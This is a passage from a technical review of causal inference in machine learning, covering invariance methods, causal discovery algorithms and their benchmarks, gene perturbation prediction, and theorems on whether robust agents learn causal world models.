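Measurement error can have a similar effect, and Machlanski and colleagues mention noisy records as one reason why causal features may predict poorly. Suppose exposure has the same true effect on liver damage in both factories, and both record exposure with an error variance of 10. The best prediction of liver damage from recorded exposure is 0.50 times the recorded value in factory A, where true exposure has a variance of 10, but 0.67 times the recorded value in factory B, where true exposure has a variance of 20.

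These explanations help defend the theory, but they don't make it easier to use, because developers rarely have error-free records of every cause. Nastl and Hardt had said they were testing how realistic the theory's assumptions are, so the two groups agree on much of this. They differ mainly on whether the results count against causal modelling or only against choosing features by their causal labels.

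Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal features would win. They generated outcomes from

$$y = a x + s\, b^\top r + \varepsilon$$

where x is a causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features and ε is noise with a variance of 1. In training, s was 1. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When s was −1, which reverses the relationship between r and y, the model with only x did better.

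A simple case shows how much the relationship has to change. Suppose r is a single feature that is independent of x and has a variance of 1, and b = 1. The errors are then

$$\text{all features: } (1 - s)^2 + 1, \qquad \text{causal feature only: } s^2 + 1$$

With s = 1, the error is 1 for the model with all features and 2 for the causal model. With s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. The model with all features is better as long as s is above one half, so the causal model would predict better if the non-causal relationship lost more than half its strength, even without reversing. However, the simulation computes y from r, so if it is read literally as a causal model, r is a cause of y too. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what happens when any relationship changes than about causes in particular.

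### The kind of shift in common benchmarks

A fair test of causal models needs data in which non-causal relationships change a lot and causal ones don't. Many standard collections probably don't meet this requirement. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of their seven image collections, a new setting changes which images appear but probably not which label is right for a given image. The exception is Colored MNIST, which is artificial.

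Arjovsky and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. When people label photographs by looking at them, the image is a cause of the label, and people in different places mostly apply the same rule. The probability of each label given the whole image should then stay the same, so ordinary training has a good chance of working with enough varied data. The researchers expected IRM to help more where the label comes from elsewhere, for example when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

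Nastl and Hardt suggest a similar explanation for their tables, that if each setting is a reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), but it isn't generally true if they also depend on the outcome, as in the example of the clinic with more flu cases.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues have studied which benchmarks could reward causal models. Machlanski and colleagues cite the Salaudeen group's "spurious correlation reversal condition" as an example of how large a shift may have to be before a model that uses non-causal correlations loses its advantage. Nastl and Hardt report that Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo obtained promising results on two sets of real images, the camera-trap pictures and Spurious PACS. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, IRM's advantage on the camera-trap pictures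 was within the margin of error, so any benefit on those pictures may depend on the method or on how researchers divide the locations.

Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where causal methods might also help. The first is predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, who don't get the care that made asthma look protective. The second is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the software that records patients' data. In both, someone can say in advance which relationship probably won't hold, whereas a developer who just divides a table by race or region lacks this knowledge.

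Causal models clearly predict better in simulations where a correlation in the training data is absent from the new setting. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (Pichler and Hartig, 2023) simulates a study that predicts lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume, where lung volume is a collider. Models with all three features did best on new cases from the same study. In a simulated trial that removed the correlation between lung volume and the treatment, models with only smoking and diet did better.

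Pichler and Hartig also found that choosing the right features may not be enough. They gave several algorithms two strongly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. Random forests, which average many decision trees, wrongly attributed part of the effect to the other feature. A neural network was nearly correct, except when they trained it with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. A model that divides an effect wrongly between two features can still fail when the correlation between them changes.

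### Invariance as a remedy in 2026

Some researchers still present invariance as the solution to distribution shift. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) argues that reliable predictions in new settings require causal structure, and recommends IRM for finding it. According to its theorem, a model that uses environment-specific features will do badly in some setting, while a model that uses only causal features will do as well as possible in all of them.

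The second part is essentially the worst-case guarantee and needs the same conditions. The proof of the first part assumes that any feature with a stable relationship to the outcome must be causal. The factory example contradicts this, since the enzyme is an effect of liver damage, yet its relationship to the damage, given exposure, is the same in both factories. The enzyme would become unreliable only if something changed the blood test or how livers release the enzyme. The theorem therefore gives no reason to drop a non-causal feature unless such a change is likely.

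Fokoué supports the argument with four simulations. In one, an ordinary model's error becomes about 18 times as large when a correlation reverses, while the causal model's error barely changes. But the causal model also receives a variable that directly affects the outcome and that the ordinary model doesn't have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of causal knowledge. In another, which imitates Colored MNIST, the causal model's accuracy stays close to 85% because Fokoué gives it only the shape. Fokoué doesn't train a model with IRM in any of the simulations, and cites neither Rosenfeld and colleagues nor the two large comparisons with ordinary training.

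Fokoué acknowledges that nobody has established how many settings IRM needs for non-linear models, and that it is often unclear what should count as a setting. The paper describes how IRM could learn from chest X-rays at several hospitals to ignore image resolution and use anatomy, but reports no experiment. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already proposed medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

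## Learning causal structure from data

Nastl and Hardt relied on published research and a medical practitioner to sort their features into causes and effects. For many systems, nobody knows enough to do this. A human cell, for example, has about 20,000 genes, many of which raise or lower the activity of others, and biologists know only some of these links. Causal discovery tries to infer the causal graph from data instead.

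### Graphs that fit the same data

A simulation could reproduce the clinic's training data by first giving half the people flu, then giving a fever to 90% of those with flu and 30% of those without. A different simulation could first give 60% of people a fever, then give flu to 75% of those with a fever and 12.5% of those without. Each combination of flu and fever is as common in one simulation as in the other, so no number of records would show which causes the other.

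With three variables, data can sometimes narrow down the possible causal graphs. The two graphs for the town survey, exercise → weight → blood pressure and exercise ← weight → blood pressure, imply the same independences as the reversed chain, blood pressure → weight → exercise. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. The collider exercise → weight ← blood pressure instead makes exercise and blood pressure independent in the whole town, so data could distinguish it from the other three graphs, but could not distinguish those three from one another.

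Two graphs without loops are Markov equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined to each other. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, which fall into 11 groups of equivalent graphs. The six graphs that join every pair form one group. The hospital's graph of asthma, care and death is one of these six, so independence tests on the hospital's records could not determine the direction of any arrow.

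### What the algorithms assume

Inferring a graph from independences in the data requires assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Suppose running burns 300 calories but makes the runner eat 300 more. The two effects on weight cancel out, so an algorithm that finds no correlation between running and weight would wrongly leave out both. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) note in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that faithfulness can't be tested. Exact cancellation is unlikely if the strengths of the effects are unrelated, but it is more plausible in living things, which have many mechanisms for keeping temperature, weight and blood sugar steady.

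Most algorithms also assume that there are no hidden confounders, which could look like arrows.

Stronger assumptions about noise can determine the direction of every arrow, as when relationships are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. For example, suppose two coins are tossed, each scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails, where X is the first coin's score and Y is the sum of both. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of +1 or −1, whatever X is. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 but wrong by 1 when Y is 0. The size of the error depends on the input only when predicting X from Y, which identifies X as the cause. With bell-curve noise, this difference disappears.

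### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses independence tests to find a group of Markov-equivalent graphs. Suppose flu and another virus cause fever, and fever causes sweating. Researchers who don't know about these causes survey a large random sample of people and run the algorithm on the data.

1. Join every pair of variables with a line, which gives six lines.
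2. Test each pair for independence. Having flu is unrelated to having the other virus, so remove that line.
3. Test the remaining pairs among people with the same value of a third variable. Among people with the same temperature, neither infection is related to sweating, so remove two more lines. The three that are left all end at fever.
4. Find the colliders. Flu and the other virus are both joined to fever but not to each other, and they were independent without comparing people of the same temperature. Fever must therefore be a collider, with an arrow from each infection.
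5. Orient any other line for which only one direction fits the tests. An arrow from sweating to fever would make flu and sweating independent in the whole sample, which they are not. The arrow must run from fever to sweating.

The algorithm recovered the whole graph, but one wrong result in step 2 would have prevented this. Suppose the data came from a clinic where most patients have a fever. A feverish patient without flu is more likely to have the other virus, so the two infections would correlate and the algorithm would keep the line between them. It would then find no collider and return four lines with no arrows.

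A hidden common cause produces a different kind of error. If the researchers surveyed people during a heatwave without recording who had been outside, heat could both raise people's temperatures and make them sweat. Among people with the same temperature, those without flu would be more likely to be hot from the sun, and so to sweat. The algorithm would then wrongly keep a line between flu and sweating.

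### Searching for the best score

Other methods give each graph a score and search for the highest. A common choice is

$$\text{score}(G) = \ln \hat{L}(G) - \frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

where L̂(G) is the highest probability that a model with graph G can give to the data, k is the number of quantities it has to estimate, and n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, an extra arrow that adds one quantity has to raise the first term by more than 3.45 to be worth including. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, so nobody can score them all. Greedy equivalence search (GES) adds arrows for as long as this improves the score and then removes them in the same way. For the usual models, Markov-equivalent graphs get equal scores, so the search can't choose between them either.

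In 2018, Zheng and colleagues proposed NOTEARS, which replaces the step-by-step search with the kind of gradual adjustment used to train neural networks. A table W holds the strength of every possible arrow between the d variables, and the method solves

$$\min_W \frac{1}{n}\lVert X - XW \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0$$

The first expression is the error from predicting each variable from its supposed causes. The second adds up the strengths of all the loops in the graph, with every strength squared so that none cancel out, and is zero only if there are no loops.

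### What interventions add

In the town survey, changing people's weight directly would be enough to identify the right graph among the three.

| Graph | What changes if researchers change exercise | What changes if they change weight |
|---|---|---|
| exercise → weight → blood pressure | Weight and blood pressure | Blood pressure |
| exercise ← weight → blood pressure | Nothing else | Exercise and blood pressure |
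| exercise ← weight ← blood pressure | Nothing else | Exercise |

An experiment on exercise would leave two possible graphs if neither of the other variables changed. Several methods therefore try to choose the most informative experiment. Other methods learn from experimental data, including GIES, which extends the older GES algorithm, and DCDI, a neural-network method related to NOTEARS.

### Simulations that gave away the answer

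Researchers mostly test these algorithms on simulated data, because they then know the true graph. In such tests, NOTEARS and similar methods often recovered nearly the whole graph where theory gave no reason to expect it.

Reisach and colleagues found out why. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. If A has a variance of 1 and B is A plus noise with a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 2. The error that NOTEARS minimises is the variance of the variable without a cause plus the unexplained variance of the other. For A → B, this is 1 + 1 = 2. For B → A, it is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the method correctly chooses A → B. But if A is a length in centimetres and someone converts it to millimetres, its variance becomes 100, the two errors become 101 and 52, and the method reverses the arrow.

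To measure this effect, they defined varsortability, the share of directed paths in a graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 means variance gives no information about the causal order. In their simulations, which followed common practice and had 10 to 50 variables, average varsortability was above 0.94. They also wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then predicts each one from those before it, and it did about as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse and sortnregress did no better than a random ordering. The PC algorithm's tests don't depend on units, so rescaling doesn't affect its results.

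In real measurements of signalling proteins in cells, varsortability was 0.57, and no method consistently outperformed the others. A high score in the old simulations is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real data.

Data can still contain clues to the causal order after the variables are rescaled. In a chain where each variable is the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, rising in the direction of the arrows. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a more general pattern, in which variables later in the causal order are often easier to predict from all the others. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) found that the strength of this pattern varies a lot with the type of graph. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) gives a way to simulate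 data without the pattern, so that researchers can check whether an algorithm uses any other information.

### Tests on genes

Biologists can now intervene on genes at a scale few other sciences can match. They use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to lower the activity of one chosen gene in each cell, then measure the activity of thousands of others. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) used such data in *CausalBench* to test causal discovery algorithms. The data covered about 163,000 cells from each of two human cell lines, with interventions on 622 genes in one and 383 in the other.

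Nobody knows the true graph for these genes, so the researchers used indirect measures. If a graph has an arrow from gene A to gene B, lowering A's activity should change B's. The researchers measured the average size of this change across all the arrows. They also calculated the false omission rate, which is the share of gene pairs without a path from A to B in the graph where lowering A did change B.

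Methods that use interventions did no better than those that use only undisturbed cells, although in theory they should. GIES, the version of GES that uses interventions, was no better than GES on either cell line. GRNBoost, a decision-tree method not based on causal theory, ranked first on one cell line and second on the other. Sortnregress, which Reisach and colleagues designed to expose a flaw in simulations, ranked third and first, respectively.

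Interventions may still contain useful information despite these results. Most of the algorithms could not handle so many genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on small groups of genes and combined the results. This made genes outside a group hidden common causes. Genes also regulate each other in loops, while most of the methods assume there are none, and the measures don't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones.

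Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, separated some of these problems by testing methods on simulated cells first. They scored each graph from 0 to 1 on what share of its arrows were right and what share of the true arrows it included, giving the first more weight. With ten genes and no measurement noise, DCDI scored 0.90 and AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated examples of graphs and data, scored 0.92. GRNBoost2, which doesn't explicitly use interventions, scored only 0.53, so interventions helped here, as theory predicts.

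The advantage shrank under realistic conditions. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours with more than 50 genes, and both DCDI and AVICI became much less accurate when the simulation included realistic measurement noise. In the noisy test with 40 genes, the best method was Mean Difference, which measures only how much the average activity of gene B changes after an intervention on gene A.

Sprengel and Velten then applied the methods to skin-cancer cells. On the full set of 221 genes, no two methods' graphs shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows, so at most one method could have come close to the full true graph. Mean Difference again had the best scores. This result is partly circular, because the method and the scores both depend on how much genes change after an intervention. But Mean Difference had also done well in the noisy simulation, where the true graph was known.

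Physical devices with a known causal graph let researchers count an algorithm's mistakes on real measurements. Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann built two tunnels called "causal chambers", one with lights and polarising filters and the other with fans and pressure sensors. A computer controls the settings and records the measurements. The physics is familiar, and the team checked each chamber's causal graph by experiment. Success in a chamber would still be limited evidence that an algorithm works on cells, which have far more variables and are much harder to measure.

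### Predicting the effect of an untried intervention

A drug company may mainly want to know what will happen when it alters a gene, and a model might predict this without producing a causal graph. Several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn enough about how genes interact to predict such effects.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. In one experiment, biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the activity of 1,000 genes for the other pairs. The researchers compared them with a rule that adds up the two separate effects. If gene A alone raises a measurement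 from 5 to 7 and gene B alone raises it to 6, the rule predicts 8 for both together:

$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_{\text{control}}$$

Every model had a substantially larger error than this rule. None of the models predicted when two genes would have a surprising effect together any better than assuming that the cells would not change at all. The rule can't predict these effects, so a deeper model should help with them.

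The researchers also tested predictions for single genes that had not been altered in training. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the training results. The most accurate method was a linear model also trained on interventions in another cell line. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. This difference fits the distinction between observation and intervention, but it comes from only one comparison on four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

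*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports that a simple method beat the leading deep learning models. *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues) reports that simple averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

The main reply to the negative results is that researchers have been using the wrong measures. If altering almost any gene switches on the same stress genes, a model that always predicts this stress response will look accurate, even though it can't distinguish one altered gene from another. Slides from EMBL (2025), a European biology laboratory, show how such shared changes inflate a common correlation score. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues argue that the negative results come largely from such measurement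 flaws, and they propose measures that separate good predictions from uninformative ones.

The reply is more convincing for comparisons with an overall average than for the test on pairs, where the additive rule is informative because it uses the measured effects of the two genes. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the dispute as unresolved and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. Models may also help with causal discovery. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that discovery algorithms missed fewer links when they also received a model's predictions for genes that nobody had altered.

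### When the variables are unknown too

Genes are already named and measured separately, but the causal variables in a camera image have to be found from its pixels. Causal representation learning aims to find these variables and the links between them.

Without further assumptions, this is impossible, even with unlimited images. Suppose two lamps vary in brightness independently of each other, and that their brightnesses z₁ and z₂ both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, on some suitable scale. A program could instead describe each picture using

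$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These two numbers are also independent, with the same bell curves, and they determine the picture just as well, so nothing in the images favours one description over the other. But changing u while holding v fixed alters both lamps, so a program that learned u and v would have no variable for a single lamp. Similar constructions exist for other distributions. The same problem arises with text, where a program might mix a reviewer's politeness with their satisfaction.

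Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, set out how precisely a model can recover hidden variables under different assumptions. Under some assumptions, it can recover them only up to a linear transformation, which still allows a mixture like u and v. Under stronger assumptions about how the variables are distributed, only their order, scale and zero point remain undetermined. This remaining ambiguity is usually harmless. For example, a robot's model of a red block and a blue block would work equally well if it listed them in the other order, as long as its actions were relabelled to match.

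Interventions also help identify the variables. Changing only the first lamp changes z₁ but not z₂, whereas it changes both u and v. A program that assumes each intervention acts on one variable can therefore reject u and v. Some methods use pairs of images from before and after an intervention, and others use videos with a record of what someone changed. Labels are more direct, but they require a person to have already decided what the variables are.

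*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests a system that uses both labels and interventions. People tell the system what the variables are and provide their values for the training images. It has to learn the causal arrows between the variables, and it assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

1. Train a network to read the variables from an image.
2. Set variables to known values and correct the network's readings, for example if it tends to read a tilt of 20° as 18°.
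3. Use independence tests like those of the PC algorithm to find which variables are joined.
4. Intervene on variables with undirected lines, and orient each line according to which variable responds.

The clearest result comes from simulated images of a scene with seven variables in a chain, including dominoes, a bell and a light. After 6,000 images without interventions on the chain, the system had found all six links between variables but could not determine the direction of any. With 1,800 or 3,600 further images from interventions, it recovered the correct graph in all three runs. The same number of extra ordinary images left all six links undirected, as expected, because graphs in the same Markov equivalence class fit ordinary images equally well.

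Choosing interventions according to which lines were still undirected required no fewer images than working through the variables in a fixed order. This adaptive approach was also less reliable than the three successful runs suggest, since it succeeded in only two of three runs in two other tests with new samples. In the failed runs, a score of about 0.153 was just above the 0.15 threshold, so the system could not assign a direction and kept repeating an uninformative experiment.

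Results on other tasks varied. The system made no errors in the graph for a physical simulation of dominoes or for a robot picking up objects. On a balancing task with five variables, and so only ten pairs to get right, it made six errors and a competing method made four. Ding and colleagues report very low errors when predicting the effects of interventions, but they counted only the cases in which the system had a usable graph.

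### Graphs proposed by language models

A researcher without an expert to consult can ask a language model to draw the graph. The model needs only the names of the variables, because it relies on what people have written about them. It can therefore direct arrows that no independence test could. For example, it would draw an arrow from flu to fever, although the clinic's records fit either direction.

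A language model may be most useful for listing possible confounders. In the pneumonia example, it could suggest blood pressure, which a doctor could then check. It could also suggest causes that are well known in one field but that an expert in another might miss.

But a graph drawn from published text can't count as independent support for that text. If many papers repeat a mistaken claim about cause and effect, the model may repeat it too. It will also have less to draw on where researchers have published little, even though causal discovery is most needed for links that nobody has studied. Chevalley and colleagues note that the connections recorded in gene databases are already biased towards well-studied systems, and one of the databases they used gets some of its links from automated literature searches.

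For the same reason, high accuracy on well-known pairs, such as altitude and temperature, is weak evidence that a language model can discover causes. A better test would use relationships that researchers established only after the model's training ended. Researchers could also give the model the data but replace the variable names with letters. If its accuracy then fell sharply, its earlier answers had come mainly from the names.

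## Whether capable systems learn causal models without being given one

A language model that draws a causal graph from variable names relies on what people have already written. But a system trained only to do well at its tasks might learn a causal model because it could not do well without one. Developers would then have less reason to build causal structure in. Several theorems support a version of this idea, while tests of trained systems have given mixed results.

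### The theorem on robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study an agent that makes a decision D and receives a score U, called the utility. The score depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. A classifier fits this description, with the label as its decision. A policy π is a rule for choosing the decision from what the agent observes, and the agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of that of the best policy π\*:

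$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

For example, when flu became more common, the clinic's model diagnosed 88% of patients correctly, while diagnosing everyone with flu would have been correct for 90%. With one point for each correct diagnosis, the model's regret was 0.02.

The theorem concerns agents whose regret stays low under a large set of shifts built from local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it, or swapping yes and no. Richens and Everitt chose these because more general changes presuppose a causal graph. For instance, making fever depend on sweating would create a loop if fever already causes sweating. The set also includes mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another otherwise, and shifts that hide some of the agent's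 inputs.

There are two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility, which is true of most diagnoses but not of treatments. The second is that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment, since an agent with such a policy would never need to adapt.

Under these assumptions, in almost all environments, the best policies for all the shifts determine the causal graph, and the probabilities in it, for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. An exception is an environment where one variable changes only the spread of another, and the utility depends only on the other's average. Changing the first variable would never change the best decision, so we could learn nothing about it from the agent's choices.

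If regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model, whose worst-case error grows in proportion to the regret. This model may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model of all the relevant variables is enough to find low-regret policies.

### How choices reveal a graph

The proof relies on finding mixtures at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether the clinic's next patient will have a fever, without seeing the patient, and scores 1 if it is right. Half the patients have flu and 60% have a fever, as in the clinic's training data. These figures are consistent with flu causing fever or fever causing flu.

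A researcher tells the agent that everyone will have flu with probability q, and that a drug will prevent all fevers with probability 1 − q. If flu causes a fever in 90% of cases, the chance of a fever is 0.9q. The agent should bet on a fever once this exceeds one half, so its choice switches at q = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The researcher can work out the 90% from the switching point.

If fever caused flu instead, giving everyone flu would leave the share with a fever at 60%, and the switch would come at q = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The researcher can therefore use the bets to distinguish two graphs that are indistinguishable from the records alone. Once the researcher knows how fever depends on its direct causes, they can use similar mixtures to find the causes of those causes, and so on back through the graph.

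An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.61 when flu causes fever, so the researcher could conclude only that flu leads to a fever in 82% to 100% of cases.

### What the theorem leaves open

The agent in this example does not have to notice that anything has changed, because the researcher tells it. Richens and Everitt argue that this strengthens their result. Adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. They are right, but the theorem therefore does not explain how an agent would detect a shift. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar criticism. Real agents have to learn about changes through senses that are part of the world in which the changes happen,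 while this agent receives a description of each change from outside that world.

The set of shifts is also very large. A yes-or-no variable allows four local changes (leave it alone, swap its values, set it to yes or set it to no), so ten such variables allow more than a million combinations, before counting mixtures of them. Yet the set leaves out some ordinary changes, because Richens and Everitt do not count new selection effects as interventions. One such effect occurs when a nurse starts sending home patients who have no fever.

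Nobody has shown that an existing system meets the condition. Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, not on a system in use. They expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal a less complete causal model, but they do not prove how much it would reveal.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a robust agent. It implies that an agent without a good causal model must have high regret under at least one shift in the set, and by the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone almost never determine such a model. Richens and Everitt accept that if the training data don't determine the causal model, an agent can't learn it and so can't keep regret low under every shift in the set. They describe causal discovery as a hidden part of adapting to new settings.

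The *Summary* also objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a causal graph from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains a separate part that represents the graph and uses it to decide. An economist can similarly infer a utility function from a person's consistent bets, though the person may never have calculated one. Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy carries the same information as a causal model. This information would be enough to predict when a system will fail, but extracting it requires testing the agent under a huge number of shifts and already knowing the variables, the utility function and the limit on the agent's regret. A hospital that knew its X-ray network's regret under every such shift would already know most of what there is to learn about where the network fails.

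### Agents with long-term goals

The theorem excludes agents whose actions change their environment, such as robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to these agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead considers agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment.

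Their agent always knows the state of the environment, and every state is reachable from every other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent may fail more often than the best possible agent, but its chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here a world model means the probabilities P of moving from one state to another after each action, and the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each one with an error of at most

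$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. A researcher asks the robot to choose between two goals: turn left first and then push the door ten times with at most k successes, or turn right first and then push it ten times with more than k successes. For k = 6, the chance of at most k successes is 35%, so the robot should turn right. For k = 7, it is 62%, so the robot should turn left. The switch at 7 out of 10 suggests that a push works about 70% of the time. Checking the result of each push counts as a step, so these goals have a depth of 21, and the estimate from a perfect agent is guaranteed to be within 0.14 of the true probability. At a depth of 1,001, the bound is 0.02 for a perfect agent and 0.03 for one that achieves its goals half as often as the best possible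 agent.

Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. If a robot always picks the action most likely to work at the next step, its choices show which action is better but reveal little about how likely each one is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no useful limits on those probabilities.

They also trained an agent in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for a model to be recoverable, at least in a small environment.

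The world model in this result contains less than a causal graph. If a state consists of two variables that change together, the probabilities of moving between states can be the same whichever variable causes the other. An agent can use those probabilities to plan perfectly for any goal, but to predict what happens when someone intervenes on one of the variables, it would also need to know which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than generalising to new tasks. An agent that performs a very wide range of tasks in one setting may therefore fail when the setting changes.

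### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Three papers from 2026 relax the conditions of the 2025 theorem or question what it means. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their environment. The extension requires the agent to achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, since otherwise it could choose between the two options at random.

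Cifuentes admits that this result is odd, because it applies even to an agent that can't observe anything. After its first choice, such an agent can achieve the test goals by moving at random for as long as necessary. It needs only enough arithmetic to judge which option is more likely, and it may succeed without ever knowing that it has. The theorem might be false if there were a time limit. The test goals are in effect questions about the probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent must have information about them to choose well. The theorem would be more informative if it assumed success at the tasks people actually give to robots.

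*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of bets. When the environment is partly hidden, simple bets are not enough to recover probabilities, because an agent should bet on success whether the chance of success is 60% or 90%. Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a lottery with a known chance of winning as the alternative. The agent should switch to the lottery once that chance exceeds the chance of success, so the point where it switches reveals the probability. In a fully observed environment, the choices of an agent with low average regret reveal the effects of its actions but generally not counterfactuals. Nayebi stresses that the tasks determine what an agent has to represent, so a test that never requires a distinction can't force the agent to learn it.

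*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to infer from experience which environment it is in. Suppose a delivery robot reaches the same corridor in two buildings, and it should turn left in one and right in the other. If it does well in both, its memory on reaching the corridor must differ between them. The paper calculates the minimum difference between the distributions of its memory states in the two buildings, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the minimum is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the robot always reaches the corridor, loses 10 points for a wrong turn, and has an average score within 1 point of the best possible.

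This answers part of the objection that the earlier agents receive a description of each shift. But a robot's memory can differ between the two buildings only if something looked or behaved differently before the corridor. If nothing did, no robot can do well in both. The clinic is in the same position as long as its unlabelled records fit several explanations.

### A board game and a solar system

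Researchers can examine a trained network's internal activations to see whether it contains something like a world model. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict legal next moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its activations represented which squares were occupied and by whom. When the researchers altered the activations to change a piece, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for boards outside the training distribution. Richens and Everitt regard this as evidence that the network learned and used a representation of how its data arise.

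This is good evidence, because the researchers intervened on the representation instead of only finding a correlation. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, since the rules never change and the list of moves completely determines the board.

The orbits of planets are a harder test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in a very large number of simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law, by which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

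$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They used what they call an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a trained model on a small amount of data for a new task and examines how the model extends what it has learned to other cases. If a model's predictions of orbits rest on Newtonian mechanics, it should easily learn to predict other quantities from the same theory, so the new task was to predict the force on a planet.

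The transformer's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, they got a complicated expression with no physical meaning instead of Newton's law. The expression changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. They also gave several large language models examples of forces in a prompt, and those models' predictions didn't follow Newton's law either, although their training text must have described it many times.

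The same probe gave less favourable results for networks trained on Othello. These networks, which had been trained only to predict legal moves, tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

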